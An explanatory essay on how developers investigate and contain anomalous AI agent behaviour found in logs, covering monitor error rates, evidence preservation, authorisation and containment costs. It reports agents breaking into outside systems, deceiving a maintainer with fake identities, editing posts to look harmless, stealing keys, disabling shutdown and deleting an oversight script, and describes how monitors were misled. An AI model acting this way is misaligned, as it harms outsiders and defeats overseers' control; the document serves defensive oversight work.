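# How developers should act on anomalous AI agent logs before intent is established

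## What can an agent's log show, and what does it leave open?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, passes the model instructions and connects it to tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. The model reads its instructions, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for many hours without human intervention.

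Developers record agent runs in transcripts. A transcript contains the instructions, the tool calls (the commands the agent issues), the results and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Some transcripts show agents doing things nobody asked for. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had disclosed a similar failure earlier that month. A developer in that position has to act on the transcript well before anyone knows why the agent did what it did.

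Staff cannot read every transcript, so AI does most of the reading. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models called monitors review transcripts of agents' completed work and flag suspicious activity. People then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. In one such exercise, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Newer monitors intervene sooner. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity and trigger a pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, while Anthropic's system blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task.

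A flag means that a monitor or a person has marked a transcript for review, not that a problem has been found. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Anthropic had made the first scan deliberately broad, so the ratio of incidents to flags doesn't measure how good a monitor can be.

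Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tighter filter, a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, its quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that slipped through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 examples. A transcript with no flags may therefore still contain dangerous actions.

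### One deletion, several histories

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "The build is too slow. Clear out whatever is holding it up." (A build turns source code into a working program.) The project includes a small script that copies every command the agent runs to the company's safety team. Forty minutes in, the agent deletes the script. The build speeds up, the agent reports success, and a monitor flags the transcript. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such events, opens with a similar case, in which a model deletes oversight code and may have done so only to reduce delay.

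The deletion is an anomaly, meaning a logged event that departs from what the developer expected or permitted, whatever its cause. At least four sequences of events could have led to it.

The instruction may have been ambiguous. Perhaps the user meant old temporary files, the agent took "whatever" literally, and the script did slow the build. Anthropic keeps an internal log of episodes like this from its engineers' daily work. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

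A tool failure is another possible explanation. The agent may have searched for other code that relied on the script, but the search tool cut off its output without an error message, so the script looked unused. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists similar faults, including agents that cannot see all the logs from the code they run.

Haste would also explain the log. In that case, the agent noticed that the script had something to do with monitoring but went ahead without checking because the build was still slow. In a similar real case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification.

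Last, the agent may have realized that staff used the script to monitor it, and deleted the script so that its later commands would not be recorded.

All four histories leave the same delete command, faster build and report of success. The chain of thought might distinguish them, if the developer kept it and it contains the consideration that mattered. If the search tool was faulty, even a full transcript may not help, because a truncated result can look exactly like a complete one and the evidence is in the tool's own error log. There are also explanations beyond these four. Anthropic's auto mode engineers plan for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and such text in the project could also have caused the deletion.

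The ambiguous instruction and the faulty tool both lead to a mistake: a harmful or unauthorised action that the agent took without recognising it as such. Haste is recklessness, which means pressing on with a task despite signs that doing so could cause harm. Deliberate evasion is a knowing violation, an action the agent took although it represented the action as against its user's or developer's wishes. ("Represented" is a cautious word, and researchers dispute what it means for a model to know or intend anything.)

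"Misalignment" is harder to define because the sources disagree about what it covers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a bad action as misalignment only if the system knew that it violated the user's intent, which excludes the reckless deletion. Anthropic's assessment of the 2026 break-ins counts recklessness as a form of misalignment. Its auto mode engineers describe the standard case as an agent pursuing its own goal, and classify overeager helpfulness separately. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about the deletion and still classify it differently, so an incident report is more useful if it records what the agent did and what it appears to have recognised.

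### Four questions and the records that bear on them

Developers have four separate questions to answer, using different records: what happened, whether it was within the agent's authority, why the agent did it, and what it would do elsewhere.

| Question | Records that bear on it | In the deleted-file case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Tool calls and results, timestamps, snapshots of the file system, the tools' own state and error logs | Did this agent's command remove the script, and what went unwatched afterwards? |
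| Was it authorised? | The developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, permissions, and how the agent got its access | Did "whatever is holding it up" cover the safety team's script? |
| Why did the agent do it? | The chain of thought, everything the model read beforehand, tool faults, records of training and of recent changes | Which history is the true one? |
| What would it do elsewhere? | Other transcripts of the same model, plus the exact version and settings needed to run it again | Would it delete a monitor in another project, or after a clearer instruction? |

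Answers to the first two questions can yield established conduct, which is an action that corroborated records show happened and was outside the agent's authority. The term does not cover motive. To help establish what happened, Ezell and colleagues want developers to store the inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffolding component. Even these records can have gaps. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots that may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Records may also have been deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

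It is often hard to establish whether an agent's action was authorised. Under the auto mode classifier's rule, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Yet in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Permission was also unclear in the 2026 break-ins, where the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but none of them stated which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised its target as a real company but attacked anyway. It wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target.

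Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's actions into three kinds: system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the material the agent reads; and cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute. User prompts and outside web content help identify only contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help identify only system factors. The chain of thought, the model's actions and the log's timestamps and identifiers help identify all three. The chain of thought is therefore unusually valuable, but they warn that it does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on such cases, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses, which investigators must then test by changing the agent's situation and observing what it does.

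A single transcript cannot settle the fourth question, because it records only one run and the system might have acted differently on the next. During a test, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into outside accounts, realised that its surroundings were real and immediately stopped. A reader with only that log would credit the model with restraint. But when Anthropic reran the model from points within the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns.

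### Two opposite errors

A developer who has only the log can mistake a fault for malice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers fed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

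The essay's ten cases illustrate an argument and are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often suspicion proves unfounded. At least one case is also less benign than its inclusion suggests. The essay includes Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions because they stemmed from overzealous efforts to finish the user's task. Anthropic's later assessment cites reckless actions by the same model, such as a search for user credentials, as an earlier instance of misalignment.

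Still, the error does harm. Suppose the search tool caused the deletion, but the company concludes that its agent is evading oversight. The company pays for heavy new controls, and the tool keeps cutting off results until another agent deletes something else. A run of sensational false alarms also makes a true one harder to believe.

The opposite error is to explain away a real warning, as Anthropic has described doing. Its July 30 disclosure presented the break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that reading and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing. This is a more serious verdict,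 but Anthropic has not concluded that all the models knew the break-ins were real. Monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought and found that they would have missed the worst of the incidents, because the model's talk of a simulation led them to conclude that the harm was not real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers also dismissed some valid flags as false positives. The flags concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its enclosure and attack other systems. Dismissing a valid flag can therefore allow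 training to reinforce the behaviour the flag was meant to catch.

The usual way of rationing staff time encourages the same error. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe, and acknowledges that its follow-up investigations may miss subtler misalignment. One deleted script could easily go uninvestigated under that approach. A filter that requires approval before any destructive command would probably be enough if the agent was confused. But if it was evading oversight, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that it would work around the filter, and the company would believe it had fixed the problem.

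Delay adds to the damage, whether staff dismiss a warning or no monitor raises one. The office of US Representative Casar complained to Anthropic that the earliest incident in its account, from April 2026, had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August.

### Where the public cases come from

Most of the public cases come from tests and training rather than from agents working for customers. All four Anthropic incidents occurred in security evaluations run by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the standard safeguards of a public release. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August from its own testing, and the OpenAI models that escaped a sealed environment did so during an evaluation. Anthropic considers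 security evaluations unusually likely to produce such conduct, because they favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. It believes the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, though it is judging its own product.

There is less evidence from everyday work than from tests, and the events are milder. Anthropic's internal log includes one agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a live database. Both cases come from the company's own employees, whose sessions it can inspect. A developer may have no transcript to examine if a customer's agreement rules out storage, so the small number of published customer cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A company that finds its monitoring script gone can learn more from the test incidents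 about how an investigation can go wrong than about how likely each of the histories is.

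## How is a flagged log turned into an established fact?

Before a company can ask why its agent deleted the monitoring script, it has to show that this agent deleted it and that nobody had permitted the deletion. Staff secure the records, put the events in order, check them against evidence the agent did not produce, work out what the agent was allowed to do, and look for similar runs. This is a lot of work for a single flag, and when misconduct is rare, most flags turn out to be false.

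### Why a good monitor produces mostly false flags

A hypothetical company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions and do something bad in 10 of them. The company's monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 bad sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let p be the share of sessions that are bad, s the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged session is bad is then

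p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

In the example p is 0.00001, so harmless sessions far outnumber bad ones. A monitor that caught every bad session would hardly help, since only 10 of its 1,010 flags would be real. Cutting the rate of wrong flags tenfold, to 0.01%, would help more. Then 9 of 109 flags would be real, about 8%, though staff would still clear about eleven agents for each one they caught.

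A second review can remove almost all the false flags if its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. With the same error rates as the monitor, it would pass about 8 of the 9 real flags and 1 of the 1,000 false ones, so nearly 90% of the remaining flags would be real. But two reviewers who read the same chain of thought don't make independent mistakes, so a second review helps most when it uses different evidence. Talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitors about its worst incident, for example, and could mislead a second reader in the same way.

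The example also leaves one bad session among 998,991 that nobody flagged. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart and several other groups, recommends sampling unflagged transcripts as well, to measure what a monitor misses. Random sampling is close to useless for events this rare, because staff who read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions would have a 1% chance of picking the bad one. The guide also suggests running a deliberately broad scan first, for instance for any use of the internet, and then examining the results by hand, which suits this case better.

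How much error is acceptable in a log search depends on its purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Because such deletions are rare and easy for a person to confirm, the paper recommends a search that misses as few as possible and leaves people to discard the false flags. Someone who wants to know whether a behaviour causes failures needs to limit both missed cases and false flags. A company looking for deleted monitoring scripts can likewise accept false flags, provided it doesn't publish the number of flags as the number of incidents.

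### Securing the records

Developers first need to stop anyone, including the agent, from changing or deleting the evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation becomes necessary. Anthropic already had a somewhat similar policy when they wrote. Its usual retention period was 30 days, extended to up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. An extension can only save a log that is flagged before the default period ends. For example, Anthropic found a January 2026 incident in August. If that incident had been a customer session on the 30-day schedule, the transcript would have been gone by March.

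Evidence outside the company can disappear as well. In the incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026, an agent that had drawn criticism on the code-sharing site GitHub edited its earlier posts there to look harmless. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agents had left behind. Removing it was right for the site's other users, but an investigator needs a dated copy first.

Dubois and colleagues recommend tidying a collection of logs before analysis, which can include removing incomplete runs. That makes sense for measuring a model's ability, but an incident investigator should keep those runs, because a run that crashed or that somebody stopped in alarm may be the one that matters.

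Ezell and colleagues sort the records worth keeping into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information.

| Kind of information | What it contains | What it can settle | What it contributes to a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content, chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs of the scaffolding, timestamps | What the agent did, in what order, and what it had read by then | The complete inputs to the model |
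| System documentation and access | Model version, records of changes, training methods, scaffolding code, settings | Whether a design flaw or a recent change made the behaviour likely | The same version and settings, and access to the model itself |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether a tool failed, what it let the agent do, and how the agent got access | The tool in its original state |

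Some causes of anomalies never appear in activity logs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to cause this. No transcript of a flattering conversation could have revealed that, but a record of changes at least gives investigators somewhere to look. Similarly, if a shopping agent orders the wrong item, the item may already have been in the basket when the agent arrived, and only the tool's earlier state can show this.

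The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how the lack of these records limits an investigation. Researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the fault, and public notices describe the attack. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine from these notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and the records of changes to Microsoft's defences.

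To rerun the incident, investigators need the saved transcript, the exact model and system version, the scaffolding code, the same software environment, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between attempts. In serious cases they may also need access to the model's internal workings. Even then, a rerun only shows what the system tends to do under those conditions, so investigators still need the original records to establish what it did during the incident.

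### Rebuilding the sequence

The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, far too long for a reader to remember in full. Anthropic numbered each piece of reasoning by the action that followed it, so the chain of thought for action 100 is whatever the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. With numbering like this, an investigator can identify when the agent received a piece of information and check which actions came later.

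Suppose the timeline for the deleted script shows that at minute 31 the agent searched for code that relies on the script, at minute 36 it opened the script, and at minute 40 it deleted it. An innocent mistake is then harder to believe, because the agent had the script's contents in front of it before the deletion, including the lines that sent the agent's commands to the safety team. If the agent never opened the file, it may have known only the file's name. The order of events doesn't show why the agent deleted the script, but it limits what the agent could have been reacting to.

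Faults outside the agent's control belong on the same timeline. Dubois and colleagues list signs of these, including missing commands, refused permissions, dropped connections and malformed or truncated tool outputs. They suggest reading the turns around the moment of interest, perhaps five before and five after, and reading some transcripts in full.

AI can help with this reading, but Dubois and colleagues report that a model asked to assess a transcript sometimes starts doing the task in the transcript instead, or claims to have found content that is not there. They advise making the model explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the relevant lines so that a person can check them. Simple word searches can miss relevant passages. In the guide's worked example, agents refused to carry out security exercises, and a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear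 refusals that used other wording. A search for "delete" would likewise miss a script that the agent had overwritten with an empty file.

People's judgements need checking too. For anything subjective, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, ideally ones who have not seen the AI's labels and do not know what result the researcher expects.

### Finding evidence outside the agent

A tool call in a transcript proves that the agent issued a command, but not that the command worked. It may have failed, or succeeded only on a copy. For the deleted script, a snapshot of the file system would show whether the file was gone. The safety team would have independent evidence, because its feed of the agent's commands would have stopped at minute 40.

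In AISI's case, the first evidence came from outside the agent's transcript. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test AI models' hacking ability. On July 28, 2026, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. The network traffic, the transcript and a public web page all pointed to the same conduct, and the traffic and the web page did not depend on what the agent wrote about itself. A human maintainer of the project had also seen the code and refused it.

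Anthropic had a different kind of outside evidence. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

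The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company could initially reach two of the three affected organisations, and that neither had noticed the intrusion. Investigators learn much more by asking a system's owner to check its logs for a particular hour than by asking whether anything seemed wrong.

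### Establishing what the agent was permitted to do

Even when an action certainly happened, the agent may have been authorized to take it. To decide, an investigator needs every instruction the agent had received. Kirgis and colleagues point out that instructions can come from the task, the scaffolding and the company that supplies the model, so perhaps no one has the complete set. Instructions from different sources can also contradict each other.

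The standard that an agent appears to have failed may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 tasks from a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff, and found errors in 25. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy that the agent had to follow, so an agent could lose marks for obeying its instructions. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the rest had faults in the database or the grading. With the flawed tasks removed, the average share of tasks that models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A developer who finds an apparent violation should check that the standard is correct before blaming the agent.

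The AISI case concerns what agents did with internet access they had been given. AISI had deliberately opened the internet to them so that they could download tools, so nothing escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 actions that it classes as unsanctioned. The worst sequence was the attempt to insert malicious code into the open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. It also sent people messages and files, some with harmful contents, to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

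In the agent's defence, AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. AISI accepts that its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But the agent acted this way in some runs even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, and permission to download tools does not cover impersonating strangers. GitHub's terms of service provided an outside standard, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke them.

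The owners' lack of consent is the stronger ground for calling the attacks unauthorised. Neither AISI nor Anthropic owned the systems and projects that its agents attacked, so neither could have authorised the attacks, however loosely its instructions were worded. Anthropic's exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. In its July post, Anthropic treated attacking an external system as consistent with such a task. That may affect how much to blame the model, but the companies whose data it took had not agreed to take part.

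AISI's finding is a good example of established conduct. Several records confirm what the agents did, and the people they targeted had not consented. The finding does not depend on when the agent understood that its actions were real, which AISI says it cannot yet be certain about.

### Searching for similar runs

AISI's alert led staff to one run. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and narrowed them to 10. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Treating the 19 actions as separate events when calculating a rate would be a mistake, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some runs were also connected. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts,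 and later agents found and used them. Developers searching for similar runs should therefore also check whether one run influenced another.

Anthropic had to search on a much larger scale, and its first search was incomplete. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 security test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It published the results on July 30 and dated the earliest incidents to April.

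The list of runs was incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, partly to disclose quickly, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because nobody had given it those transcripts.

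The wider search then covered 481 million transcripts. It also included training environments, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of subagents, which are helper agents that do parts of a main agent's work. Just under 2% of the transcripts (9.2 million) went to a second review, and the search found no other incident as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search worked. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. Milder cases may remain, since Anthropic's statement covers only those as severe as the four. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, so logs of misconduct confined to a local machine, such as deleting a monitoring script, might never have reached the second stage.

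### What the public incident counts measure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue of 44 cases, and its counts depend heavily on how the cases were collected. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of AI models. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose these 18 cases as the most interesting after a quick review of a larger group. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published accounts of its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because Anthropic publishes more. METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public sources happened during real use, which makes the catalogue a useful supplement to the test incidents, but METR warns that many of those accounts contain very little detail.

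METR scores each case for deception and for "overreach", which it defines as how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went. The overreach score looks like a description of the agent's conduct, but the word "knowingly" makes it partly a conclusion about the agent's mind. Records can establish how far the deletion of a monitoring script exceeded the task, but whether the agent knew it was exceeding the task is still in dispute. A developer who cited a high overreach score as evidence of a knowing violation would therefore be arguing in a circle. It would be better for an incident file to record how far the agent went separately from whether it knew, and to leave the second entry blank until someone has tested it.

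Another weakness of the scoring is that METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each level of severity, and seven of the cases concern that same model. Dubois and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. It is unknown whether that happened here.

METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on transcripts, but METR would also have found no case if an agent had succeeded, because nobody would have caught it. METR says it cannot rule out more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

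The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, works from users' public posts. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected 3,391,950 X posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. An AI filter kept 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each from 0 to 9 as evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, about one in 205. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

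Of the 698, 516 (roughly three quarters) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. At that score, the evidence makes a scheming-related explanation more plausible than an innocent one, but it is partial, or the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 sample posts. Two human experts agreed at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That shows the model reads posts much as experts do, but not whether the posts are accurate. Users can doctor screenshots, and even genuine ones lack the system documentation or tool information that would reveal a fault. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic. They compare their data to the UK scheme through which patients report reactions to medicines, where single reports are uncertain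 but patterns can be informative.

The number of incidents found rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, so increased discussion of the subject does not explain the whole rise. Neither figure measures how many agent sessions people ran, and rapid growth in use could produce more incidents even if agents misbehaved at the same rate.

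Later figures are hard to compare with this series. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the Observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double June's. But the paper had already reported 319 cases in the 32 days to March 12, so either the numbers fell in between or the Observatory changed how it counts. Eastern Eye gives a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 and reports that the Observatory considers its figures an underestimate. Most of the posts come from software developers, and a case is counted only if somebody notices it, thinks it significant and posts it on X. For example, the user whose agent deleted the monitoring script saw a faster build and a report of success, so they would have had no reason to post about it.

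## What should a developer do before the cause is known?

Suppose the company now knows that its agent deleted the monitoring script without authorisation. It may need weeks to learn whether the cause was a vague instruction, a faulty search tool, haste or deliberate evasion. Meanwhile, the agent keeps its permissions, and copies of it are running in other projects. The company can only estimate what the agent will do next, but it has to decide on containment, meaning temporary measures that stop further harm, such as pausing an agent or revoking its credentials.

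Developers have good reason to base that decision on risk rather than motive. If an agent copies a firm's customer records, the firm has lost control of the same records whether the agent was confused or evasive. Motive also takes time to establish, and developers can get it wrong, as Anthropic did when it published an interpretation of its models' conduct in July 2026 and later withdrew it. It would be unfair for a company to suspend an employee on a 5% suspicion, but pausing a program on the same suspicion is not a punishment, and the company can restart it the next day.

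An agent that evades oversight on purpose is more likely to cause damage again than one misled by a broken tool. Motive therefore matters because it affects the probability of further harm, which a developer can estimate while still unsure of the cause.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

Containment makes sense when

p × H × r > C

Here p is the probability of further harm before the inquiry ends if the developer does nothing, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that the measure would prevent, and C is the loss the measure would cause over the same period.

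In an invented example, staff put the chance of a mistake at 95% and the chance of a knowing violation at 5%. If the agent made a mistake, they see a 1% chance that it will do serious damage before they finish investigating. If it knowingly broke a rule, they see a 20% chance. The overall probability is then

p = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195, or 1.95%

If the damage would be $5 million and a pause would prevent 90% of it, the expected saving is 0.0195 × $5,000,000 × 0.9 = $87,750. The company should accept a pause that costs $30,000, even though staff are 95% sure that the agent made a mistake. Nearly half of the expected saving ($42,750) comes from preventing damage by a confused agent, which is much less dangerous than an evasive one in this example but nineteen times as likely.

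On the same figures, a pause would save $45,000 on average if staff were certain of a mistake, and $900,000 if they were certain of a knowing violation. A pause that costs less than $45,000 makes sense in either case, so the company gains nothing by waiting to learn the cause. If the pause costs $200,000, it makes sense only if the chance of a knowing violation is above about 18%, so a quick test of the cause could be well worth running first.

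A measure can satisfy the formula and still be a poor choice. Suppose narrowing the agent's permissions would cost $5,000 and prevent 60% of the expected damage, or $58,500, while a full pause would cost $60,000 and prevent $87,750. Both satisfy the formula, but the pause costs $55,000 more and prevents only $29,250 more in damage, so the company should narrow the permissions.

### What the formula leaves out

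How well a measure works can depend on the cause. An instruction to leave monitoring scripts alone might prevent 90% of the damage from a confused agent but only 30% of the damage from an evasive one, which could ignore the instruction. The expected saving in the example then falls from $87,750 to $57,750. Developers who don't know the cause should therefore prefer measures that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a network block enforced from a machine the agent cannot reach.

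The probabilities are also guesses. If an evasive agent had a 50% chance of doing damage instead of 20%, the saving would rise to $155,250. Staff should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. If a cheap measure is worth its cost at every plausible value, they don't need to keep debating the exact figure.

Some harms, such as a death or the exposure of medical records, can't sensibly be given a price. The formula also doesn't show who bears each loss. The developer bears most of C, in delayed work and lost sales, while outsiders who never agreed to the experiment may bear most of H. A company making the calculation itself will be tempted to count C in full and underestimate H. One safeguard is to set some stopping rules in advance that require no calculation, such as ending the run after any unauthorised access to another organisation's system.

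Repeated false alarms can make pausing expensive even when the cost of each pause looks small. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example raised about 1,000 flags, of which 9 were real. If each real flag carried a 20% chance of $5 million in further damage, pausing after every flag at $30,000 a pause would cost about $30 million and prevent about $8 million of damage. Staff would probably start to dismiss flags long before the thousandth pause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off between sensitivity and alert fatigue as unsolved. The trade-off favours cheap, narrow pauses at the flag stage, such as holding one session until somebody looks at it, and broader measures once the records support the flag.

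### Choosing an interim measure

A developer who may be wrong about the cause should prefer measures that are easy to undo. The table starts with the most reversible.

| Measure | What it prevents | How the developer reverses it | What evidence it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing by itself, but staff can intervene sooner | Remove the extra monitor | Little, unless the agent notices and behaves differently |
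| Narrower permissions | Actions outside a smaller permitted set | Restore the old permissions | What the agent would have done, unless staff log its refused attempts |
| Revoked credentials | Use of particular accounts and systems | Issue new credentials | Open sessions and any records available only through them |
| Pause | All further action by the agent or model | Restart, with some lost work | Working memory and temporary files |
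| Withdrawal | All use, including by customers | Slowly, since customers may have replaced the product | The working system, if staff dismantle it |

Whether a measure can be reversed doesn't determine how well it works, and revoking an agent's credentials achieves little if the agent can make new ones. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server in late June 2026. When the company discovered this on July 5, it revoked their credentials and rebuilt the server. Agents took it over again on July 13 and stole its signing key, a secret the server uses to certify credentials as genuine. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key, along with code for using it, in a publicly readable part of the server's storage and made themselves a new administrator credential.

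A pause can also miss models that are still running. OpenAI began stopping one set of tests on July 19. It reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped training and using the main model and models derived from it. On July 29 staff found one more saved version of a model from the same family still running. A developer who keeps a current list of everywhere a model runs can stop it much faster.

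Speed matters because agents act quickly. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack, described below, involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. If a person must approve each pause, much of the harm may happen before anyone reads the alert. An automatic hold on a single session is easy to lift, so it requires little evidence.

### Saving the evidence before it goes

Containment can destroy the records investigators would later need to explain the incident. Many agents work on temporary machines that disappear, along with any files and open connections, when the run ends. Rebuilding a compromised server wipes its disk. Closing the loophole an agent used is necessary, but it changes the conditions investigators would need to run the agent again.

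If the harm is ongoing, staff should first disconnect the agent from the network, using a control it cannot access. That usually leaves time to suspend the agent's machine without shutting it down and to copy its memory and disk. They can then save the other records needed for a rerun, including the text in the model's context window. They should delete accounts, rebuild machines and change the software only after saving these records. If the network block fails, or the agent has access elsewhere, staff should stop the harm even if the copy is incomplete.

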